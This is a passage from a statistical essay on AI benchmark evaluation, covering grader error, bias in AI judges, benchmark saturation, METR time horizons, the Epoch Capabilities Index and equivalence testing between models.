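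| Corrected, a separate sample for each model | 5.0 points | 7.2 | 0.7 |

Correcting for grader error restores the size of the gap between two models but doesn't make it easier to distinguish from chance, because the correction increases the standard error by at least the same factor. Estimating *S* and *T* from one sample shared by both models loses almost no precision, since an error in either estimate shifts both models' scores in nearly the same way. But this works only if the grader's true *S* and *T* are the same for both models.

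### When the grader treats models differently

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of A's correct answers but 88% of B's, perhaps because it handles B's writing style better. B then scores 75.6% and A scores 72.5%, even though A is better. Here, a difference of 4.4 points in *S* would be enough to cancel A's 5-point lead. Near the top of the scale, *S* matters much more than *T*, because strong models give few wrong answers for the grader to accept.

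*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Two AI judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both were much better at marking Qwen's answers (*J* = 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (*J* = 0.09 and 0.18).

| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
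| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared *S* and *T* | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate *S* and *T* | −0.2 (interval −63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (interval −64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected and shared-correction estimates are both significantly negative, so the wrong model appears clearly stronger under either one. The shared correction enlarges the error because it divides a gap that already has the wrong sign by a small *J*.

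The last row uses a method that combines human and AI marks for each model separately:

estimate = average human mark + λ × (average judge mark on the other answers − average judge mark on the human-marked answers)

If the judge's marks are a poor guide to correctness, the weight λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human marks. Here it identified the right winner but made the lead about three times too large.

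Lee and colleagues favor the simple correction because it still works when the human-marked sample has a different share of correct answers from the full test, while prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. But an evaluator can usually avoid this problem by drawing the human-marked answers at random from the test, and can't ensure that a judge treats two models alike. Prediction-powered inference is therefore safer for comparing models.

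AI judges may treat models unequally because they favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in a medical evaluation, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. The effect depends on the measure. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' answers, yet gave it fewer raw points than the other judges did. Raw points are hard to compare across judges because some are stricter than others.

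A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate favoritism from real differences in quality, for instance by using tasks whose answers can be verified. Favoritism also doesn't always change the ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency toward the judge's own family, but adjusting for it left the models in the same order.

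### Judges weaker than the models they mark

A judge can also reverse a ranking without favoring any model if it is less capable than the models it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Each extra right answer is marked wrong because it differs from the judge's, so A scores 90% and B scores 85%, although B answered more questions correctly.

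In a less artificial test, Dorner and colleagues graded MMLU using Llama-3 70B's answers as the key. Those answers were 79% accurate, and using them changed the ranking of the top ten models considerably.

A judge that agrees closely with human marks can still put two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with people on a share *r* of answers, its errors could all raise one model's score and lower the other's, so only gaps above 2 × (1 − *r*) are certain to have the right sign. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that recent judges marked 96.6% of answers correctly with a basic prompt, which guarantees the order only for gaps above 6.8 points. That threshold assumes the worst case, but the errors were concentrated in ambiguous cases, which accounted for 359 of the 406. The judges marked only 62% of ambiguous cases correctly, and more detailed prompts raised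 that to at most 66%.

Agreement can also be high when the judge is useless. If a model answers 95% of items correctly and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge's marks match the correct marks about 90% of the time, and the average score is correct. But *J* is zero, and the judge would also give a much weaker model 95%.

### Omni-MATH-2

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the failure on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, was due to the dataset, the judge and the models. A mathematician checked every problem, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for marking against a short answer, for example because they asked for a proof or referred to a missing image. On 28 of the 61 problems with missing images, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer. The benchmark's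 grader, a small open model called Omni-Judge, marked 27 of those replies as incorrect.

Ballon and colleagues then had both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini mark five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems.

| | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
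| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Kimi leads Gemini by 3.6 points with one judge and trails it by 3.1 points with the other. Both gaps are more than four standard errors in an unpaired comparison, so more problems wouldn't settle which model is better. The choice of judge matters more on harder problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter.

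The two judges gave GPT-5 scores only about a point apart but disagreed on 338 of its answers. Two mathematicians checked 100 of these disagreements. Fourteen came from faults in the dataset, mostly wrong or incomplete answer keys. Of the other 86, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4%, usually because it misjudged whether two mathematical expressions were equal. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge mismarked about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or 7% of the test. GPT-5's total score hardly changed because errors in opposite directions mostly canceled out, which did not happen for Gemini.

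Even a better judge can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family. GPT-5 mini, the judge, followed the key and marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

We can't tell from the study whether each of the remaining failures was the model's error or the judge's, because nobody checked the answers on which the two judges agreed. But the study shows that a score of 83% can reflect the judge's limits as much as the model's.

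### Patches that pass the tests but not review

Unit tests don't have an AI judge's preferences, but they check only part of what makes code useful. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study of 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers of the software projects reviewed the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

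To measure that noise, METR had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points lower than the test scores. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

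The adjustment uses the correction formula with *S* = 0.68 and *T* = 1, so it assumes that maintainers never approve a bad patch. If they approved 5% of bad patches, the corrected score would be 46% instead of 50%. METR's error bars also leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected score between 43% and 63%.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others worked but were poorly written. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what they can do. Patches that pass the same tests can also differ in quality, which matters more for comparing models. The maintainers reviewed similar numbers of test-passing patches from GPT-5 (61) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

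Tests can also reject good work. When METR's maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid patch for only one of 27 tasks. In May 2026, Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, reported a much higher false negative rate of 25% for SWE-Bench Pro, along with 8% false positives. These appear to be shares of all attempts, so *S* isn't 75%. If 60% of the attempts were truly correct, *S* would be 1 − 0.25/0.60, or 58%, and *T* would be 1 − 0.08/0.40, or 80%. *J* would then be 0.38, and a 5-point gap would shrink to about 2 points.

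### How much human marking a judge can save

If people have to mark a sample anyway, an evaluator might ask what the judge adds. Dorner and colleagues show that unlimited marks from a judge make a set of human marks worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. If the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the model's own score, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge then at most doubles the value of the human marks, however many answers it marks.

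The actual saving is often smaller. In the example with *S* = 0.80 and *T* = 0.95, ρ² is 0.25 for model A, so the grader makes 200 human marks worth about 268. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's binary marks more than doubled the value of the human marks only when a leading model marked the much weaker Llama-2 7B.

The limit assumes that marking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Comparing a final answer with a key is often easier, which may be why GPT-5 mini could mark models stronger than itself fairly well on Omni-MATH-2. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it marks, the limit rises from two to four.

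The simple correction can be less precise than using the human marks alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with *S* and *T* both at 0.90 helps only if the model's true score is between about 17% and 83%. For a model whose true score is 95%, both would have to be about 0.96. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

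Adding more judges doesn't necessarily make grading more accurate, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three language models grade 84 cases that a specialized grading model had gotten wrong with high confidence. The language models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

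### Calibrating a grader on human marks

An evaluator can check a grader in five steps:

1. Draw answers at random from every model in the comparison, including answers that the grader accepted.
2. Have people mark them without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name, and measure how often the people agree with each other.
3. Calculate *S* and *T* for each model, with Wilson intervals.
4. Compare *S* and *T* between models. Fiedler recommends comparing *J*, but *J* can be equal when *S* and *T* are not. If *S* is 0.90 and *T* is 0.80 for one model, and the reverse for another, *J* is 0.70 for both. Yet if both models are truly at 90%, they score 83% and 73%.
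5. Report the uncorrected and corrected gaps with their intervals, and say which method produced the correction. If *J* is low or differs between models, make a weaker claim.

It also helps to read the grader's errors. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of memory, a linguist examined the cases where two AI judges differed from human marks. The judges had similar error rates, 5.0% and 6.2% of 1,543 questions, but made different kinds of errors.

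Passing these checks doesn't prove that a grader treats two models alike. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in *J* between the same two models. Their true scores were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge. Prediction-powered inference put the gap within a point of zero.

People must mark many answers to detect a small difference in *S*. If *S* is about 0.95 and people mark 200 correct answers from each model, a difference must exceed 4.3 percentage points to be significant. Lowering that threshold to one point would require about 3,650 correct answers per model, and most benchmarks have fewer items than that.

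When two models have similar scores, it is more efficient to check the items on which the grader gave them different verdicts. If there are 60 such items in a test of 500, people need to mark only 120 answers to find out how many of the apparent wins are real. They should also mark a random sample of the other items, because the grader may have given both models the same verdict when only one was right.

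## Tracking the loss of separation over time

A benchmark can pass all the checks in the earlier sections and still stop separating frontier models a few months later, when better models come out. To notice this in time, an evaluator has to repeat the main measurements on a schedule and keep the results.

### A dated record

The record below is for an invented benchmark of 500 items. An audit found 15 items with wrong answer keys, so the estimated ceiling is 97%.

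| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62% | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| Fifth-best score | 48% | 69% | 85% | 92.5% |
| Gap in standard errors, unpaired | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gap in standard errors, paired (Wang's rule) | 6.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Headroom to the estimated ceiling | 35 points | 19 points | 7 points | 2 points |
| Sound items that the best model fails | 175 | 95 | 35 | 10 |

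Published scores alone stop separating these models in July, based on the 2.7-standard-error threshold for a top five. The benchmark still has seven points of headroom then, so anyone who waits for the headroom to run out will notice the problem too late. Item-level results would keep the benchmark useful for about another quarter.

Each snapshot should list one entry per model, because several reasoning settings of the same model would fill the top five with near-copies and shrink the gap. It should also give the benchmark version, harness, reasoning effort and resource limits. Keeping the models' answers allows regrading of old snapshots if someone finds a mistake in the answer key.

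Test conditions can change unintentionally, for example when a host updates its software. An evaluator can catch this by rerunning the same old model at every snapshot. An open-weight model is the best choice, since no company can alter or withdraw it. Suppose the old model scores 80% on 500 items and half of its variance is prediction noise. The difference between two runs then has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a shift of more than 3.5 points suggests that the conditions have changed. Averaging the shifts of three such models would lower the threshold to about 2 points.

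### Three trajectories

Recent benchmarks have gone from very low scores to high ones within about a year.

| | Early best score | Later best score | Average rise per month | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, revised set) | 6.6 points | about 760-fold |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | 7.1 points | 13-fold |
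| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 3.0 points | 27-fold |

The last column uses odds because a point is harder to gain near either end of the scale. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro changed more than twice as fast in points as scores on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index had the larger total change in odds, but over a longer period.

The FrontierMath figures come from two versions of the test. Epoch AI's repair of the test raised GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 score from 38% to 58.5%, so a chart that joins the two versions shows a jump of about 20 points with no change in the model. The repair matters less over the whole period, since a score of 5% on the old version corresponds to about 8% on the valid problems if models failed all the faulty ones.

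QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. But the tier had stopped separating better models from Fable 5 in June, when Fable 5 failed only five of the 41 problems. Even a model with a perfect score would have beaten it on only those five, and an exact paired test needs six to show a significant difference. From June on, a single run couldn't show that any new model was better than Fable 5, including GPT-6 Astra, which solved 40 of 41.

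On SWE-Bench Pro, the warning in the record would have been a best score above the estimated ceiling.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A gap of 20 points would be more than three standard errors even with only 100 projects and without pairing the results by project. The benchmark separates first place from second very well, but second and third are tied, so the record should also include the gaps lower in the ranking.

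### What 60 benchmarks show about age and design

Three cases are too few to show which kinds of benchmark last longest. Akhtar and colleagues looked for patterns across their 60 language benchmarks, 29 of which scored high or very high on their saturation index. They recorded each benchmark's age, size, accessibility, answer format, languages and construction method.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues report that the trend was not statistically significant, although they write in the abstract that saturation rates increase with age. The sample was too small to show reliably whether they do. Even if all 60 benchmarks had been split evenly between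 the youngest and oldest groups, the 11.6-point difference in saturation rates would have had a standard error of 12.8 points.

The real link with age may be stronger than this. Benchmarks needed an up-to-date leaderboard to be included, and those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. These rules probably excluded some older benchmarks that saturated quickly and fell out of use. However, comparing old and new benchmarks on one date doesn't show how any of them changed over time. Old benchmarks may be more saturated because they were written for weaker models, rather than because developers have spent years optimizing for them.

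Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger tests were less saturated, and they call test size one of the strongest predictors of saturation. But the index is calculated partly from test size, which accounts for part of this link. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 87%. With 100 items, the default index is 0.96, or very high saturation. With 100,000 items and the same scores, it is 0.25, or low. More items do improve precision, but a correlation between test size and this index isn't independent evidence of that. A fairer test would check whether larger benchmarks have larger raw gaps between first and fifth place.

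The same problem affects the regression that combines all the properties. It explains 88% of the variation in the index, but one of its predictors is also used to calculate the index, and it fits many properties to only 60 benchmarks.

The finding on private test sets is weaker still. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the data doesn't appear to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of the 60 are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated 6.5% of the time. So even if none of the four private sets had been saturated, their lower saturation rate would not have been significant at the 5% level. Comparing the index values is more sensitive than comparing yes-or-no labels, but an average of four values is still very uncertain. The study couldn't have detected a moderate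 benefit from private test sets, so it can't rule one out.

Keeping questions private can prevent models from memorizing them, but a benchmark can still saturate as models get better at the subject. Most FrontierMath problems are private, and scores on Tier 4 still rose from about 5% to saturation in 14 months.

Expert curation was the only design choice that seemed to help. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as old benchmarks that remained unsaturated. But the groups differed considerably in age (*p* = 0.0017), which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Experts also wrote GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, and frontier models still reached 96% or more on both. Expert questions probably take longer to saturate because they are harder,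 but they don't protect a benchmark indefinitely.

The other comparisons have similar problems:

- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated, but about 21 months older.
- Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice, and benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest.
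- Citation counts had no significant link with saturation after adjusting for age.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

When a benchmark saturates, its record ends, and the next benchmark starts again from a low score. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into one scale so that the record can continue. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They fit a curve to each benchmark:

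expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter IRT curve, applied to the score on a whole benchmark instead of a single item. The slope depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. Scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability if the items are all about equally hard, and slowly over a wide range if they run from easy to very hard.

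Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The published index uses the same method with different units.

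The two parameters show where a benchmark stops being informative. Scores are between 10% and 90% when a model's capability is within 2.2/α of the difficulty. Outside that range the curve flattens. Combining the curve with Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives the smallest detectable difference in capability:

1.96 ÷ (α × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

Here *p* is the expected score and *n* is the number of items. The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark with 500 items, a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, and compares each model with a slightly weaker one. The last column converts the result into time at a rate of 0.55 units a year.

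| Capability | Expected score | Smallest detectable difference | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 10% | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 2.55 | 90% | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 3.00 | 98% | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| 3.50 | 99.8% | too few failures to tell | — |

Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another in capability. This invented benchmark could separate many of them if their capabilities were near 2.0, but near 3.0 it could barely separate the first from the tenth.

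The parameters are least reliable for new, hard benchmarks. If all the scores are close to zero, they lie on the flat part of the curve, and very different curves fit them equally well. Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Faulty problems can also inflate the difficulty estimate, because the basic curve assumes that scores can reach 100%. If 38% of a benchmark's problems are faulty, a model that solves half of the sound ones scores only 31%, which makes the benchmark look harder than it is. Ho and colleagues relax this assumption in one of their robustness checks.

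A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fitted curve predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues' error bars show how far one model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse. This is a sensitivity check, not a confidence interval, so it doesn't show whether two models differ significantly.

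Combining benchmarks can't separate models that none of the benchmarks separates on its own. If every model near the frontier scores 98% on all the old benchmarks, their positions depend on the few new ones whose curves are still steep. A task that every model fails doesn't separate them either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. We learn something from this about how far the models are from that standard, but a pass-or-fail verdict can't rank six models that all fail.

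### METR's time horizons

METR also measures models on one scale, but uses human working time as the measure of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope. The scale is easy to understand and has no fixed maximum, but estimating *h* requires tasks on both sides of it. In 2026, models began to run out of tasks that were long enough.

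| Date (2026) | What METR did or reported |
|---|---|
| January 29 | Released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| February | Described the larger set as nearly saturated |
| March 3 | Corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter |
| March 20 | Published an analysis of how much the results depend on modeling choices |
| May 8 | Added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks |
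| November 20 | Published results from a new set with longer tasks |

The clearest sign of trouble was the width of the intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons had been doubling about every 89 days since 2024, so this interval covers nearly 11 months of progress. Its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set.

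The interval extends much further upward than downward because the model failed too few long tasks. The set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The set has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, and a few tasks can change a result. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12.0 hours to 7.2, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

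The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. In the original data, occasional failures on very short tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

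These problems affect the size of a model's lead more than the order of the models. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the interval includes variation from the choice of tasks, which two models share. A paired comparison would cancel much of this shared variation, so overlapping horizon intervals don't show that two models are equal. Understanding AI makes a similar point about Opus 4.6, which was clearly better than its predecessors, though it was hard to determine by how much.

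Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that no one completed under timed conditions, 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) applies a different correction, for people's failed attempts, which raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

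The doubling time of the horizons is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task's length is too high by the same factor, all the horizons are too high by that factor and the growth rate is unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, the people whose times were used for the harder tasks may have been more skilled, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

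Even a correct growth rate can be misleading if equal proportional increases in task length don't add equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the time horizon may partly reflect models passing through a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

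Adding longer tasks restores the upper end of the scale but also changes the estimates for models already measured. When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Mixing old estimates from one task set with new estimates from the other would show growth that didn't happen, so METR recalculated the older models' estimates on the new set.

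The November update has a similar drawback. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Longer tasks give METR failures to measure again, but they make its measure of task length less accurate.

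### Forecasting when separation will end

The Benchmark Health Index includes a forecast of a benchmark's headroom. Zhu and colleagues fit a straight line to the benchmark's scores over time, use its slope to project the current average 30 days ahead, and subtract the result from 100%. If the line slopes downward, they use the current headroom instead. The forecast makes up 20% of the headroom component, and so about 7% of the whole index.

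The forecast has very little influence on the health index. If scores on one benchmark rise by 7 points a month, about as fast as the best SWE-Bench Pro score did, and scores on an otherwise identical benchmark don't rise at all, the two health indices differ by only 0.005.

The projection also doesn't cleanly measure how much headroom a benchmark will lose. In eight of ten benchmarks for which Zhu and colleagues list both figures, the headroom projected for 30 days later is larger than the current headroom. For Humanity's Last Exam, the projected figure is 67% and the current one is 62%. The current figure gives more weight to capable models, while the projection starts from a plain average that weak models pull down. For frontier models, it is better to project the best scores than the average of all models.

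Thirty days is a cautious horizon, and Zhu and colleagues don't use it to predict a saturation date. Extending a straight line further would predict scores poorly because they follow an S-shaped curve. The table compares a straight line with the curve for the invented benchmark with a slope of 4 and frontier progress of 0.55 units a year.

| Current best score | Months until 95%, straight line | Months until 95%, S-shaped curve |
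|---|---|---|
| 5% | 103 | 32 |
| 50% | 10 | 16 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 |

A straight-line forecast is far too slow at the start and too fast from the middle onward. The curve does better only if its slope is known, and it usually isn't when a forecast would be most useful. If the best model scores 5% on a new benchmark, a slope of 4 implies 16 months until 50% and a slope of 10 implies about 6 months, yet both curves fit the 5% score equally well. An unrecognized ceiling on scores also causes errors. A forecast of when scores on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 would reach 95% would have been meaningless, because more than a third of its problems were faulty.

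Progress can also depart from its trend. On January 14, 2026, when the record was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The working week that Faisal reports for November is near the top of Cotra's range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

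A forecast in log-odds with a wide range is more defensible than a single date. On the Remote Labor Index, the log-odds of the best score rose by about 0.25 a month between October 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, the best score would reach 90% in about ten months. It would take five months at twice the rate and 20 months at half the rate, which gives a range from April 2027 to July 2028. These estimates assume that a score of 90% is attainable. Two data points are too few to show whether the rate is speeding up, and the next snapshot will narrow the range more than a better formula would.

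## Deciding whether to keep, repair or replace a benchmark

When the top scores on a benchmark bunch together, its maintainers may have to replace it. Sometimes correcting it or adding questions is enough, and sometimes nothing is wrong with the benchmark. The table lists five possible causes of the bunching, and several can apply at once.

| Cause | Sign | Test that confirms it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
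| Models have mastered the task | Top scores are close to the audited ceiling | The same models also solve new items of the same kind | Move to harder tasks, and keep the old test for smaller models and for catching regressions |
| Items or graders are faulty | Strong models fail the same items, or scores stop rising well below 100% | Experts read the failed items and a random sample of the rest | Correct the faults, then regrade or retest every model |
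| There are too few items | The models tie here but differ on similar tests | The minimum detectable difference is larger than the smallest gap that matters | Pair the results, add items or repeat runs |
| Training data contained the items | A model can reproduce items or their original solutions | The gap between models changes on new items | Replace the exposed items |
| The models are equally good | The tie recurs on other tests of the same ability | An equivalence test | Keep the benchmark and choose between the models on price or speed |

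When the best models score near the maximum, the easiest first step is to read the questions they fail, because there are so few. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company, the top model misses about nine of the 198 questions.

Contamination is harder to confirm, because new items are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. If every model's score drops by the same amount, the new items are probably just harder. An unfair advantage for one model appears as a change in the gap:

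change = (A − B on old items) − (A − B on new items)

Suppose two models score near 90% on 200 old items and 200 new ones. Under Wang's rule for paired comparisons, the gap between the models has a standard error of 2.1 points on each set, and the change in that gap between sets has a standard error of 3.0 points. The check will therefore usually miss an unfair advantage of less than about 6 points. It also misses contamination that helps both models equally.

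### Showing that two models are equal

A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two models are equal. On a ten-question test, a 20-point gap is only two questions and isn't significant, but one model may still be much better than the other. To support a claim of equality, an evaluator needs an equivalence test.

The evaluator first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside that margin:

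gap − 1.645 × SE > −δ  and  gap + 1.645 × SE < δ

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

On Vals AI's list, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.20% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.44%, at less than a fifth of the price per token. A customer might accept a loss of up to 2 points for that saving. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points, and the 90% interval runs from −1.8 to 3.3 points. It includes zero, so the gap isn't significant. But it also includes gaps above 2 points, so the models aren't equivalent by the customer's standard either. The leaderboard leaves the question open. (The scores look like averages of two runs, which would narrow the interval somewhat, but even in the best case it would reach 2.6 points.)

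With one try per question, 198 questions could never show equivalence within 2 points at this level. Even if both models scored 95%, the interval would extend 2.5 points in each direction. The number of paired items needed to show that two equally good models are equivalent, with 80% power, is about

items = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

For a 2-point margin near 95%, that is about 1,020 items, or twice as many without pairing.

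With enough data, a gap between two models can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists March 2026 ratings from the vote-based Arena leaderboard, where Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of direct votes. Around 2,000 votes between the two models would be enough to detect that lead, but many users wouldn't care about it.

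Models can also tie on one test and differ clearly on others. On September 1, 2026, a Google model led Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list, 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Fable 5.1 ranked first, and Google ranked seventh among developers. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because the index covers more office work and programming than science questions. The near-tie on GPQA Diamond doesn't show that the models are equally capable in general.

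### What it costs to detect a small gap

Suppose one model would score 96% and another 94% on an unlimited supply of similar items. The number of items needed to detect that 2-point gap with 80% power in an unpaired comparison is

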